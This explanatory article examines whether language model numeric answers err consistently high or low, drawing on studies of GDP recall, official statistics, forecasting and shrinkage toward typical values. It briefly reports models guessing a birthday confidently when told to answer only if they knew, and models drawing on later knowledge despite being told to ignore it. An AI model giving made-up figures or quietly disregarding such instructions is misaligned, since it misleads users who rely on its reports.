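# Whether language model numeric errors are biased in a consistent direction

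## Errors, bias and noise in the numbers a model gives

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions with a number, such as an unemployment rate, a population or the share of patients who recovered. Some of these numbers are wrong, and anyone who puts them into a report or dataset needs to know how large the errors are and whether the numbers tend to be too high or too low. When someone adds up or averages many figures, errors in both directions largely cancel, but errors that are mostly in one direction remain in the result.

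It takes many answers to many questions to show that a model's numeric errors are biased in one direction, because any single error is either too high or too low, even if it is due to chance. For example, 9.9% of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Suppose that someone asks a model for this figure in five fresh conversations and gets 10.4%, 11.2%, 9.1%, 12.0% and 10.3%. A person who saw only the 12.0% might decide that the model overstates union membership, perhaps because old documents pull the answer up (the rate was 20.1% in 1983), while a person who saw only the 9.1% would decide the opposite. Even the full set is weak evidence of bias. Four of the five answers are too high, but a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses nearly one time in five.

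### How a model writes a number

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a huge collection of documents, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns statistics through this same process, not from a table loaded into it. If thousands of documents give the same union membership rate in similar sentences, that rate becomes a very probable way to continue such a sentence.

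Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open-weight models and the newer Llama versions have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. For example, 32.9 takes four tokens in the first scheme and three in the second. In both schemes, the model writes the number from left to right, so its size can remain undetermined until late. A number that starts with "14" could become 14.7 or 14,665. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that the position of the decimal point and the end of the number often come only after several tokens.

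At each step the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as always taking the token with the highest probability. The alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random, weighted by probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the most likely word has a 45% probability, sampling writes it 45% of the time, while greedy decoding writes it every time and so over-represents it.

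The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change the number a model gives. Suppose a model's probabilities for the union rate are 40% for the correct figure, 9.9, and 20% for 10.1, 15% for 10.3 and 25% for 11.0. If the model writes digit by digit, the first digit is "1" with 60% probability and "9" with 40%, so greedy decoding starts with "1" and ends up at 10.1. If "10" and "11" are single tokens, "9" is the most probable first token and the greedy answer is 9.9. Under both schemes, sampling returns 9.9 40% of the time, and the average of many samples is about 10.3. A question about "the model's answer" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the greedy answer, a single sample or the average of many samples. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that a Gemini model, asked one question about a year, gave 1870 every time under greedy decoding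 and 1875 give or take 5 under sampling.

The usual way to control how much a model's answers vary is a setting called temperature. At 1 the model samples from its probabilities as they stand, and lower values favor the likelier tokens. A setting of 0 should amount to greedy decoding, but in large commercial models it doesn't quite. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for historical quarterly American GDP growth. Repeated answers about the same quarter had a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature removed almost none of the scatter. The prompt told the model to reason step by step before answering, so small differences early in the text could grow. The researchers ran each query ten times and averaged the answers. Users can't adjust the temperature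 of some newer models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and an error message posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows GPT-5 mini rejecting every value except 1.

After pretraining, a model goes through post-training. One part of this, instruction tuning, trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Post-training also affects what the model does when it has no figure to give. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15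 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

### Recall, estimate, calculation and prediction

A wrong number can come from four different tasks, and a lean in one of them need not appear in the others.

Recall means reproducing a published figure from the training data, without search or other tools. Crane and colleagues use the word in this sense and distinguish it from retrieval, where the system looks the figure up in documents. An estimate is a number that the model constructs because it does not recall the published one, or because none was ever published. A user who asks for the union membership rate of a small town will probably get an estimate, based on training data about the state, the local industries and towns in general. In a calculation, the prompt contains the inputs and the answer follows by arithmetic. For example, 14.665 million members among 146.661 million workers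 is a membership rate of 10.0%. A prediction is a number given for a value that did not exist, or that nobody had released, when the training data ended. Prediction includes nowcasting, which *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes as estimating headline indicators before their official release.

Recall, estimation and forecasting are hard to tell apart from a model's output. An answer of 11%, for example, could be half remembered from a table or worked out as a plausible figure. Crane and colleagues used one prompt for a series of dates up to 2027, although the model's training data ended in 2024, so the answers changed from recall to forecasts partway through the series. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes the reverse problem. When a model "forecasts" a quarter that its training data already covers, a good result may reflect skill or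 only memory, and the two can't be distinguished from the output. Only dates after the end of the training data give a clean test of prediction. Testing recall requires figures that were certainly in the data, and for most models nobody outside the company can check that.

### Signed error, bias and noise

The signed error of an answer is the model's number minus the true number, so a positive error means the model's number was too high. The entry *measurement error* in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines error the same way, as a measured value minus a reference value. For the five invented union figures, the signed errors are +0.5, +1.3, −0.8, +2.1 and +0.4 percentage points.

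Their average is +0.7. Around that average they scatter, with a variance (the mean squared distance from the average) of 0.94. One can also square the errors themselves and average the squares, which gives the mean squared error, here 1.43. The three numbers fit together:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

1.43 = 0.49 + 0.94

The identity holds for any set of errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared error, gives the typical size of an error in the original units, here about 1.2 points. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the equation trivial but extremely important because it puts bias and noise on one scale. He suspects that noise is often the larger part of the error in human judgment.

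Bias is the average signed error over many questions, or over a stated class of questions such as percentages below 10. Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average. Five answers to a single question cannot establish a bias in this sense, because the model may be too high on union membership and too low on church attendance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) do measure bias and noise separately for each question. They keep the model fixed, ask it each question at least 30 times, and separate the error that repeats from the error that varies. Statisticians traditionally retrain the model many times instead, and measure how much of the scatter comes from training.

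Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, keep both levels in one formula. They write the signed error of answer *k* to question *j* as

e = μ + c + u

where μ is the model's overall bias, c is the further error that it repeats whenever it meets question *j*, and u is what changes from one answer to the next. (They measure error in powers of ten, so that +1 means ten times too high. This suits questions whose answers range from tiny fractions to astronomical numbers.) If someone averages N independent answers to each question, the expected squared error over all the questions is μ² + A + B/N, where A is the variance of c and B the variance of u. Asking again and again shrinks only the last term. The repeated errors c can cancel when someone combines figures from many different questions, provided that they are independent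 of each other. Neither kind of averaging touches μ.

The difference between bias and noise becomes large in totals. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the number of union members in each of 100 towns, and every town has 1,000. Each answer has independent noise of about 100 members, or 10%. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error grows with the square root of the number of towns, and the total of 100,000 is off by about 100 × √100 = 1,000 members, or 1%. If the model also has a bias of 50 extra members (5%) in every town, those errors don't cancel, and they raise the total by 5,000, or 5%.

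Checking the towns one at a time would hardly reveal the bias, because it raises the RMSE of a single figure only from 10% to about 11.2%, which looks like slightly more noise. But the bias accounts for nearly all of the error in the total. With 10,000 towns, the noise in the total would drop to 0.1% while the bias stayed at 5%. Some uses are not affected by the bias. For example, if the figures for two years are both 5% too high, the growth rate between them is still correct.

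### Two meanings of "consistent direction"

Errors can be biased in two ways. They may always be too high or always too low, like those of a scale that adds a kilogram to everything. Or they may always move the answer toward something, such as a typical value, a round number, a figure in the prompt, or a value that fits the point of the story. JCGM defines systematic error as the component of error that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", which allows for both.

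An average over all questions can completely hide a bias whose direction differs between classes of question. In 2025 the union membership rate was 4.7% among workers aged 16 to 24, 5.9% in the private sector and 32.9% in the public sector, against 10.0% overall. Suppose a model answers 7.0%, 8.0% and 28.5%. The signed errors are +2.3, +2.1 and −4.4 points, which average exactly zero. Yet each answer is closer to the overall rate than the true figure is, and anyone who knew this pattern could have predicted the sign of every error. Splitting the questions into classes reveals the bias, which is +2.2 points for the two low rates and −4.4 points for the high one.

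There are eight suspected biases of one kind or the other. The table shows what each predicts, using real figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and invented errors.

| Suspected pattern | What it predicts | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Low values come out too low and high values too high | 5.9% becomes 3%, and 32.9% becomes 40% |
| Typical | Low values come out too high and high values too low (shrinkage) | 5.9% becomes 8%, and 32.9% becomes 28.5% |
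| Small-digit | Wrong digits are more often 1, 2 or 3 than 7, 8 or 9, so figures of the right length tend to be too low | 17.7 million members become 12.7 million |
| Round | Too many answers land on multiples of 5 or 10 (heaping), with errors of both signs | 32.9% becomes 35%, and 31.3% becomes 30% |
| Anchored | The answer moves toward an irrelevant number in the prompt (an anchor), and the sign of the error depends on that number | 10.0% becomes 14% after a mention of 40 chairs |
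| Exaggerated | A difference or effect comes out too large, even where the average level is right | Men at 10.4% and women at 9.6% become 12% and 8% |
| Reversed | A comparison changes direction, or a share swaps with its complement | 10.0% becomes 90.0%, or women come out ahead of men |
| Story-confirming | The error falls on the side that supports the surrounding text | 10.0% becomes 8% in an essay on the decline of unions and 12% in one on their revival |

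Only the small-digit pattern biases answers in the same direction on every question, and only when the number of digits is right. The other patterns can produce errors in either direction, and their effects overlap. If a model puts the 10.0% rate at 15%, the cause could be a preference for round numbers, a pull toward some higher typical percentage, a larger number earlier in the prompt or an essay about a union revival. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary one factor and hold the rest constant. This is fairly easy for an anchor or a story, since the researcher can ask the same question with a different number or essay in the prompt. Testing for a pull toward typical values takes many questions whose true answers are known and widely spread. Heaping on round numbers is visible in the answers themselves, but the researcher still has to check that the true figures don't cluster on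 the same numbers.

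## What a model remembers of a published figure

When someone asks a model for a published figure, it may reproduce the figure exactly, come close, or give a plausible but unrelated number. The outcome depends largely on how often the figure appeared in the training data, how large the model is, and how many competing versions of the figure exist.

### Frequency and model size

A model is more likely to produce a figure that is repeated in its training data. Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), can also hold more facts without mixing them up. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured both effects together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service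 compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references with real records. The researchers combined this comparison with a check that each reference suited its topic to compute a quality score between 0 and 1.

The scores follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

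P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appeared in training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality score of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. With 405 billion parameters, the scores rise to 0.81 and 0.35. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, with 42 percentage points from model size and 18 from topic frequency. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since models of the same size can score differently.

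The researchers explain the curve by interference. A model stores many more facts than it has independent directions in its internal representation, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also brings up traces of others. Repetition strengthens a fact's own signal, and a larger model has less interference. The data fit this account but do not rule out others, because the researchers couldn't vary how often a topic appeared in training and measure the effect.

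Models at the bottom of the curve tend to reuse the same names and titles and vary other details. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced 215 references, and the service could verify only 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

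In the steep middle part, quality rises with both size and frequency, and many references are real papers with some details wrong. The service fully verified 30% of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The gains level off at the top, where Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.85. These averages hide lower scores on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

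All of this concerns scholarly references, and Smith and colleagues say that the curve remains untested for numerical quantities. If it does apply to them, wrong figures have two origins. A model that never learned a figure gives a number that is common in such sentences, so the direction of the error depends on whether the true value is above or below that number. A model that partly learned the figure gives a distorted version of it, such as the value for a neighboring year.

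### Official statistics

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official statistics, mostly on population and health, and asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models answered 20% of the questions correctly for Nigeria, 49% for the UK and 50% for the US. The strongest three, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on the British and American figures but only 28–29% on the Nigerian ones.

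A model can answer most general questions about a country correctly and still fail to recall its statistics. Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, where it correctly answered 96% of the questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of the 5,358 questions about statistics. They suggest the statistics are harder to recall because they are published in tables in PDF reports, while training data consists mostly of running prose.

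Two of their results fit this explanation. The models recalled figures from Nigeria's 2006 census no better than figures from a 2024 survey (9.2% against 8.6% correct), although websites have had many more years to repeat the census figures. The models also did equally well on the US and the UK, although the US is far more prominent online. But nobody has yet tested the explanation by training a model on the tables, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so the questions are not 100 independent tests.

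*NaijaFacts* does not report whether wrong numeric answers tend to be too high or too low. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models tested, graded each answer only as correct or incorrect, and refusals and blank replies counted as incorrect. If the true fertility rate were 5 children per woman, answers of 3 and 7 would both be marked incorrect. Afolabi and colleagues have released the individual answers, so someone could still calculate signed errors for the numeric questions.

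Researchers have devised several checks to distinguish wrong answers that are failed recall from those that are estimates. One is to compare the answers with every published version of a figure. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) did this in *Same Place, Different Answer* for the populations of small areas around Chicago. They found that none of the answers for whole census tracts matched any of four published figures, so they treat those answers as estimates. Another check is to set a tolerance. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) counts a month's index value as recalled if the median of three answers is within one point of the official number.

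In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) look at the probabilities behind the answer instead. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, ask whether the share price went up or down that day, and allow "unknown" as an answer. They measure recall as the total probability of "up" and "down". This total is well above zero for the years that the training data covers and falls almost to zero in 2024, just after the data ends. A high total means that the model is likely to give a definite answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

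### American economic data since the 1940s

Crane and colleagues provide what *NaijaFacts* lacks, a comparison with the official figures that keeps the sign of the error. They asked the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, without search, for four quarterly American series:

- growth of real GDP, from one quarter to the next at an annual rate
- consumer price inflation over four quarters
- the average unemployment rate
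- growth of industrial production, at an annual rate

The prompt called for the value after all revisions. It required a single number even where the model was uncertain, so the answers mix recall with estimates. Each result is the average of ten runs.

Their table of errors subtracts the model's answer from the true figure, so a negative entry means the answer was too high. The version below reverses the signs, so a positive bias means the answer was too high. Each cell gives the bias in percentage points, with the RMSE in parentheses.

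| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | +2.66 (4.37) | +0.05 (1.41) | +0.28 (0.67) | −0.65 (14.66) |
| 1950s | +0.53 (3.68) | +0.66 (1.46) | +0.08 (0.36) | −3.95 (13.45) |
| 1960s | +0.45 (3.12) | +0.28 (0.38) | 0.00 (0.11) | −3.47 (7.41) |
| 1970s | −0.01 (3.54) | +0.98 (1.19) | +0.12 (0.27) | −2.02 (7.59) |
| 1980s | +0.32 (2.36) | +0.59 (0.91) | +0.03 (0.12) | −0.75 (5.25) |
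| 1990s | +0.38 (1.12) | +0.01 (0.23) | −0.01 (0.08) | −2.33 (3.74) |
| 2000s | +0.37 (1.28) | +0.07 (0.30) | +0.04 (0.10) | +0.51 (2.77) |
| 2010s | +0.24 (1.07) | +0.06 (0.15) | −0.03 (0.07) | +0.82 (2.60) |

The model recalled unemployment most accurately. For data since the 1980s, its RMSE was 0.12 percentage points or less, with almost no bias. Unemployment moves slowly, so even a neighboring quarter's value would usually be nearly right. GDP and industrial production swing sharply from quarter to quarter, and the model missed most of those swings, although it followed many of the longer booms and recessions.

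Bias accounts for a much larger share of the error in some series and decades than in others. For inflation in the 1970s, it makes up 0.98² / 1.19², or about 68%, of the mean squared error. Subtracting 0.98 from every answer would have cut the RMSE from 1.19 to about 0.7 points. For GDP growth in the 2010s, the share is 0.24² / 1.07², or about 5%, so a similar correction would barely reduce the RMSE. With only 40 quarters in a decade, an average error of 0.24 could be due to chance. The table as a whole gives stronger evidence that the model overstates GDP growth, because the bias is positive in seven of the eight decades.

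Little of the remaining 95% of the squared error is noise between runs. Single GDP answers scatter by about 0.79 points, so the average of ten has noise of about 0.25 points (0.79 / √10). If that holds for the 2010s, this noise accounts for only another 5%. The other 90% or so is error that the model repeats each time it is asked about a particular quarter, too high for some quarters and too low for others.

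The model underestimated industrial production growth in every decade before about 2000, by almost 4 points in the 1950s, and somewhat overestimated it afterward. Testing only the postwar decades or only recent ones would therefore give a misleading picture of the bias. A pull toward one typical growth rate could explain the reversal if actual growth was higher in the earlier period, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

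The errors are much larger for the early decades. Text from before the internet is scarcer, but Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was also more volatile then, so scarcity may not be the cause. A model that always averaged several neighboring quarters would make larger errors in volatile decades even if it had equally good data for all of them.

Errors for most of the series roughly doubled over the final year before the training data ended in April 2024. This also suggests that frequency matters, although the samples are small. News reports cover a figure immediately, but books and academic papers take months or years to appear, so a recent figure has had less time to accumulate in the training data.

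### First releases and later revisions

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a first estimate of each quarter's US GDP growth and then revises it several times. The press mostly covers the first estimate, and many documents do not make clear which version they quote. A model trained on these documents therefore has several different figures for the same quarter.

Crane and colleagues compared the model's answers for 1980 to 2019 with both the first release and the fully revised figure. They looked for the weighted average of the two that best matched the answers. When they asked the model for the revised figure, the best weights were 0.59 for the revised figure and 0.41 for the first release. When they asked for the first release, the best weights were 0.34 for the revised figure and 0.66 for the first release.

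Suppose the first release for a quarter was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. The blend is about 2.6% if the user asks for the revised figure and 2.3% if they ask for the first release. Changing the question moves the answer by only about a quarter of the distance between the two versions.

Because of this blending, an answer to a question about revised growth will tend to be too low where the agency revised the figure up, and too high where it revised the figure down. This is only a tendency, because the answers still differ from the blend by about 1.4 points (RMSE). The researchers also averaged ten runs before fitting the weights, so a blend of 2.6% could come from ten answers near 2.6%, or from some runs that gave 2.0% and others that gave 3.0%. In the second case, someone who asks only once would get 2.0% or 3.0% rather than the blend.

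In most decades, the model's first-release figures were more accurate than its revised ones. In the 2010s, the RMSE was 0.55 points for first releases and 1.07 for revised figures, perhaps because online news had repeated the first releases so often. But the model overstated the first releases by 0.32 points on average, and this bias accounts for 34% of their squared error, compared with 5% for the revised figures.

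### Mixing with neighboring quarters

The model's GDP series is much smoother than the published one, which suggests that its figure for one quarter also reflects the quarters around it. This is a particular problem for researchers who ask a model to forecast as if it were at a past date, because its estimate for the "current" quarter may already include information from the next one.

To test for this, Crane and colleagues told the model not to use any data from after the quarter in question. They calculated how far growth in the following quarter differed from the prediction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. If the model had followed the instruction, its errors should have been unrelated to these differences.

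A simple comparison showed no link between the model's answers for a quarter and growth in the next quarter. A link appeared only when the analysis accounted for growth in the current and two previous quarters and for forecasters' expectations. In the data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each extra point of surprise growth in the next quarter went with an answer 0.16 points higher for the current quarter. From 1960 to 1989, the increase was 0.27 points. Over the whole period, including 2020, there was no clear link.

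Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If the model mainly smoothed the true data, they would expect a strong link even in the simple comparison. The test also assumes that professional forecasters had used all available information, which earlier research contradicts. If a later "surprise" was foreseeable, a model could have anticipated it without knowledge of the future, although Crane and colleagues consider this implausible. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, also object to the assumption and propose a test that doesn't require it.

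### Evidence from later models

Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, and studies of newer models have tested related behavior instead of repeating the decade-by-decade comparison. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three models from 2025, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the current American interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They used two versions of the prompt with the same numbers, one with the real date and the other with a false date of February 2030. In both, they told the model to ignore everything it knew about the world after a day three years before the real date. They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version.

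If the models had followed the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should have matched. They differed for all three models and all three variables, and in the cases the researchers examined closely, the differences reflected real history. For the November 2008 figures, from the financial crisis, all the forecasts were lower under the real date than under the fake one. For the May 2021 figures, from the recovery after the pandemic, the forecasts of GDP growth were higher under the real date. The direction of this kind of bias depends on what was happening in the economy at the time.

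The models may have drawn on conditions at the time, such as the crisis itself, without using later events. In the explanations for those two dates, Eliseev and Seleznev found hardly any references to events after the forecast date. Elsewhere, though, they found that Qwen3 explicitly cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation as of August 2008.

A model can't have memorized the answer in a live test, because the figure hasn't been published yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* followed four models with web search from late 2025 to May 2026. GPT-5, the best of them, roughly matched the consensus of professional economists on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. When indicators turned sharply, however, all four models' estimates stayed too close to the recent trend. Retail sales rose 1.7% in March 2026, but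 the models' last estimates ranged from 0.4% to 0.6%. Industrial production fell 0.5% in the same month, but all four models predicted growth.

The predictions were therefore too low for retail sales and too high for industrial production. This pattern resembles the smooth GDP series that Crane and colleagues obtained, but it comes from prediction with web search and may have a different cause. The economists' consensus also missed the fall in industrial production, so part of that error reflects how hard the figure was to forecast. Qwen3-235B kept its estimate of the unemployment rate at 3.9% for two months while the official rate was 4.3–4.4%, which does look like an old figure that persisted.

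A model's faulty memories may also affect its predictions. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model recalled their outcomes.

Forecasts were worst where the model recalled wrong outcomes. Compared with past questions for which the model recalled the right outcome but got supporting details wrong, ten wrongly recalled outcomes were associated with an increase of 0.20 in the forecast's squared error, and ten outcomes the model did not recall at all were associated with an increase of 0.07. These differences are large, given that always answering 50% produces an error of 0.25. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show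 whether remembered numbers are too high or too low. Gaps in the training data could have caused both the wrong memories and the bad forecasts.

For numerical series, the evidence on whether memory carries over into forecasts is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a model's reading of news headlines predicted the next day's share prices better where its recall of that day was stronger. This advantage disappeared for 2024, after the training data ended, which suggests that memory had improved the earlier results. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* found no sign that recall errors carried over into its forecasts of a consumer confidence index. Such carryover should have made the forecast change too high in months for which the model recalled too high a value, but the estimated link was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable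 from zero. Among the months with the largest changes, the system also beat a no-change forecast by the widest margin in those where the model could not recall the index.

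## Estimates pulled toward typical values

When a model estimates the union membership rate of a small town, it may have only weak information about that town but fairly good information about typical rates. A sensible estimate falls between the typical rate and the rate suggested by the information about the town. Such estimates show shrinkage, which means they are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high.

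### Why a good guess lies near the middle

Let x be the noisy memory and m the typical value for this kind of quantity. The guess is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = wx + (1 − w)m

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it should be smaller when the memory is less reliable. If the memory is right on average, the average signed error for a true value t is (1 − w)(m − t). The error is positive when t is below the typical value m and negative when t is above it, and its size grows with the distance between t and m.

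Although shrinkage biases the answers, it makes them more accurate overall. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the memory, and τ² the variance of the true values around m. Over the whole class of questions, the expected squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

The first term is the error from noise that remains in the answer, and the second is the error that the pull adds. Their sum is smallest when w = τ² / (τ² + σ²). For example, suppose union membership rates in towns have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise in the memory also has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best weight is then 0.5, so a memory of 4% becomes an answer of 7%, and a memory of 20% becomes 15%. The RMSE falls from 4 points to 2.8. Someone who tested only towns with low rates would find the answers consistently too high, but removing the pull would make the answers less accurate on average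 across all towns.

Pretraining can have much the same effect as teaching a model to take weighted averages, because it favors probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. A model that can't tell one town from others like it should therefore spread its probability over the figures for all of them, and the average of many sampled answers will be near the typical rate. This could explain the overly smooth series of past GDP growth that Federal Reserve researchers obtained from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Shrinkage should also make differences between countries or cultures look too small, because it moves both figures toward the same typical value.

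For quantities that differ by large multiples, such as populations, researchers usually measure the pull on a logarithmic scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 small models this way on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that hardly anyone knows. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When the true answer rose by one power of ten, the models' answers rose by only 0.52 to 0.79 powers of ten, depending on the model. This rate is the pull slope, and a value of 1 would mean no pull.

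The errors changed from overestimates to underestimates at a true value of about 2 million (the median across the models). A model with a pull slope of 0.65, near the middle of the range, would give an answer about 25 times too large for a true value of 200 and about 25 times too small for a true value of 20 billion. Any mistakes in the reference answers would make the pull look somewhat stronger than it is.

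The models' answers were also too high on average. In the main experiment, the mean signed error was positive for all 15 models and clearly above zero for ten of them. Combining the models' answers does not remove this bias, because no model has a negative bias to cancel the others.

### How noise can produce a bias

A pull toward the middle can arise even without any knowledge of what is typical. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose a model of how people judge how common something is. Imagine a person who estimates the share of union members by going through remembered people, each marked "member" or "not a member". The person misreads each mark with probability d. If the true share is P, the person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of the members and mistakenly counts a fraction d of everyone else. The average reported share is therefore

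P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

When d = 0.1, each mark has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether it is for a member or a nonmember. A true share of 2% then becomes an estimate of 11.6%, and 90% becomes 82%, while 50% stays the same. When the true share is 2%, there are 49 nonmembers for every member, so most of the random mistakes add to the count. Asking again and averaging the answers doesn't remove this bias, because the average settles at 11.6%.

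The formula also predicts that the reported shares of n groups that don't overlap will add up to more than the reported share of the combined group, by (n − 1)d on average. If five groups make up a whole population and d is 0.1, their reported shares add up to 130%, while the reported share of the whole is 90%. If only two groups make up the whole, such as members and nonmembers, their errors cancel and the shares add up to 100%. Earlier experiments found both patterns in people.

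Costello and Watts tested another case in which the errors should cancel. They asked people to estimate the probability of each of two events, of both happening, and of at least one happening. In probability theory, the first two probabilities add up to the same total as the last two. In two experiments, people's estimates came very close to satisfying this rule on average, although the individual estimates were biased. The researchers argue that this would be an odd coincidence if people relied on rules of thumb that ignore probability theory.

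Misreading and shrinkage can predict different errors, because symmetrical misreading always pulls a share toward 50%, while shrinkage pulls it toward the typical value. If the true share is 30% in a class where 10% is typical, misreading with d = 0.1 would raise the answer to 34%, but shrinkage would lower it. The scatter of repeated answers may also help distinguish them. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) compares Costello and Watts's model with the Bayesian Sampler, which combines remembered examples with a prior expectation, much as shrinkage does. The Bayesian Sampler predicts that repeated answers will vary most for mid-range probabilities and least near 0% and 100%, whereas Costello and Watts's model predicts the same variation at every probability.

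Costello and Watts's formula shows that errors can lean in a consistent direction without any preference for a typical value. But they wrote about human memory, and a language model does not keep a list of marked episodes to count, so the formula is not evidence that this happens inside a language model.

### How people estimate the size of groups

People show the same pattern when they estimate the size of social groups. In YouGov polls from 2022, Americans estimated on average that 21% of adults are transgender and 30% are gay or lesbian. The true figures were 0.6% and 3%. Researchers and journalists often attribute such errors to fear of the group or to heavy media coverage. If shrinkage toward typical values can explain them instead, a language model that overstates a minority's size may not be repeating a stereotype.

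Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, tested this with two international surveys. They assumed that people know the true share but shrink it toward a typical share. The shrinkage takes place in log-odds, the logarithm of a share divided by its complement:

log-odds of estimate = γ × (log-odds of true share) + (1 − γ) × (log-odds of typical share)

Here γ is the weight on what the person knows. With γ = 0.5 and a typical share of 50%, the person would estimate a true share of 2% as 12.5% and a true share of 90% as 75%.

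One survey asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about groups such as immigrants, Muslims, Christians and the unemployed. The average estimates were off in the expected direction for 95 of 98 items. Landy and colleagues found that the estimates had an RMSE of 17 percentage points against the true shares, but only 6 points against the formula's predictions. In the other survey, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share of foreign-born residents, and the RMSE was 9 points against the true shares and 5 against the formula's predictions.

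For many items, the error left after applying the formula had the opposite sign from the original error. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. The formula's good fit does not prove that people reason this way. Landy and colleagues note that several other psychological models produce a similar curve, and Costello and Watts's formula also raises small shares and lowers large ones.

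If uncertainty causes the pull, less certain people should show more of it. In *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) asked 400 Americans to estimate the sizes of 24 groups, including some that nobody is likely to fear, such as people who live east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated the ten larger ones. Those who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers shrank their estimates more toward typical values. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Shrinkage explained the errors far better than biases about particular groups did, and people made the same errors about Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

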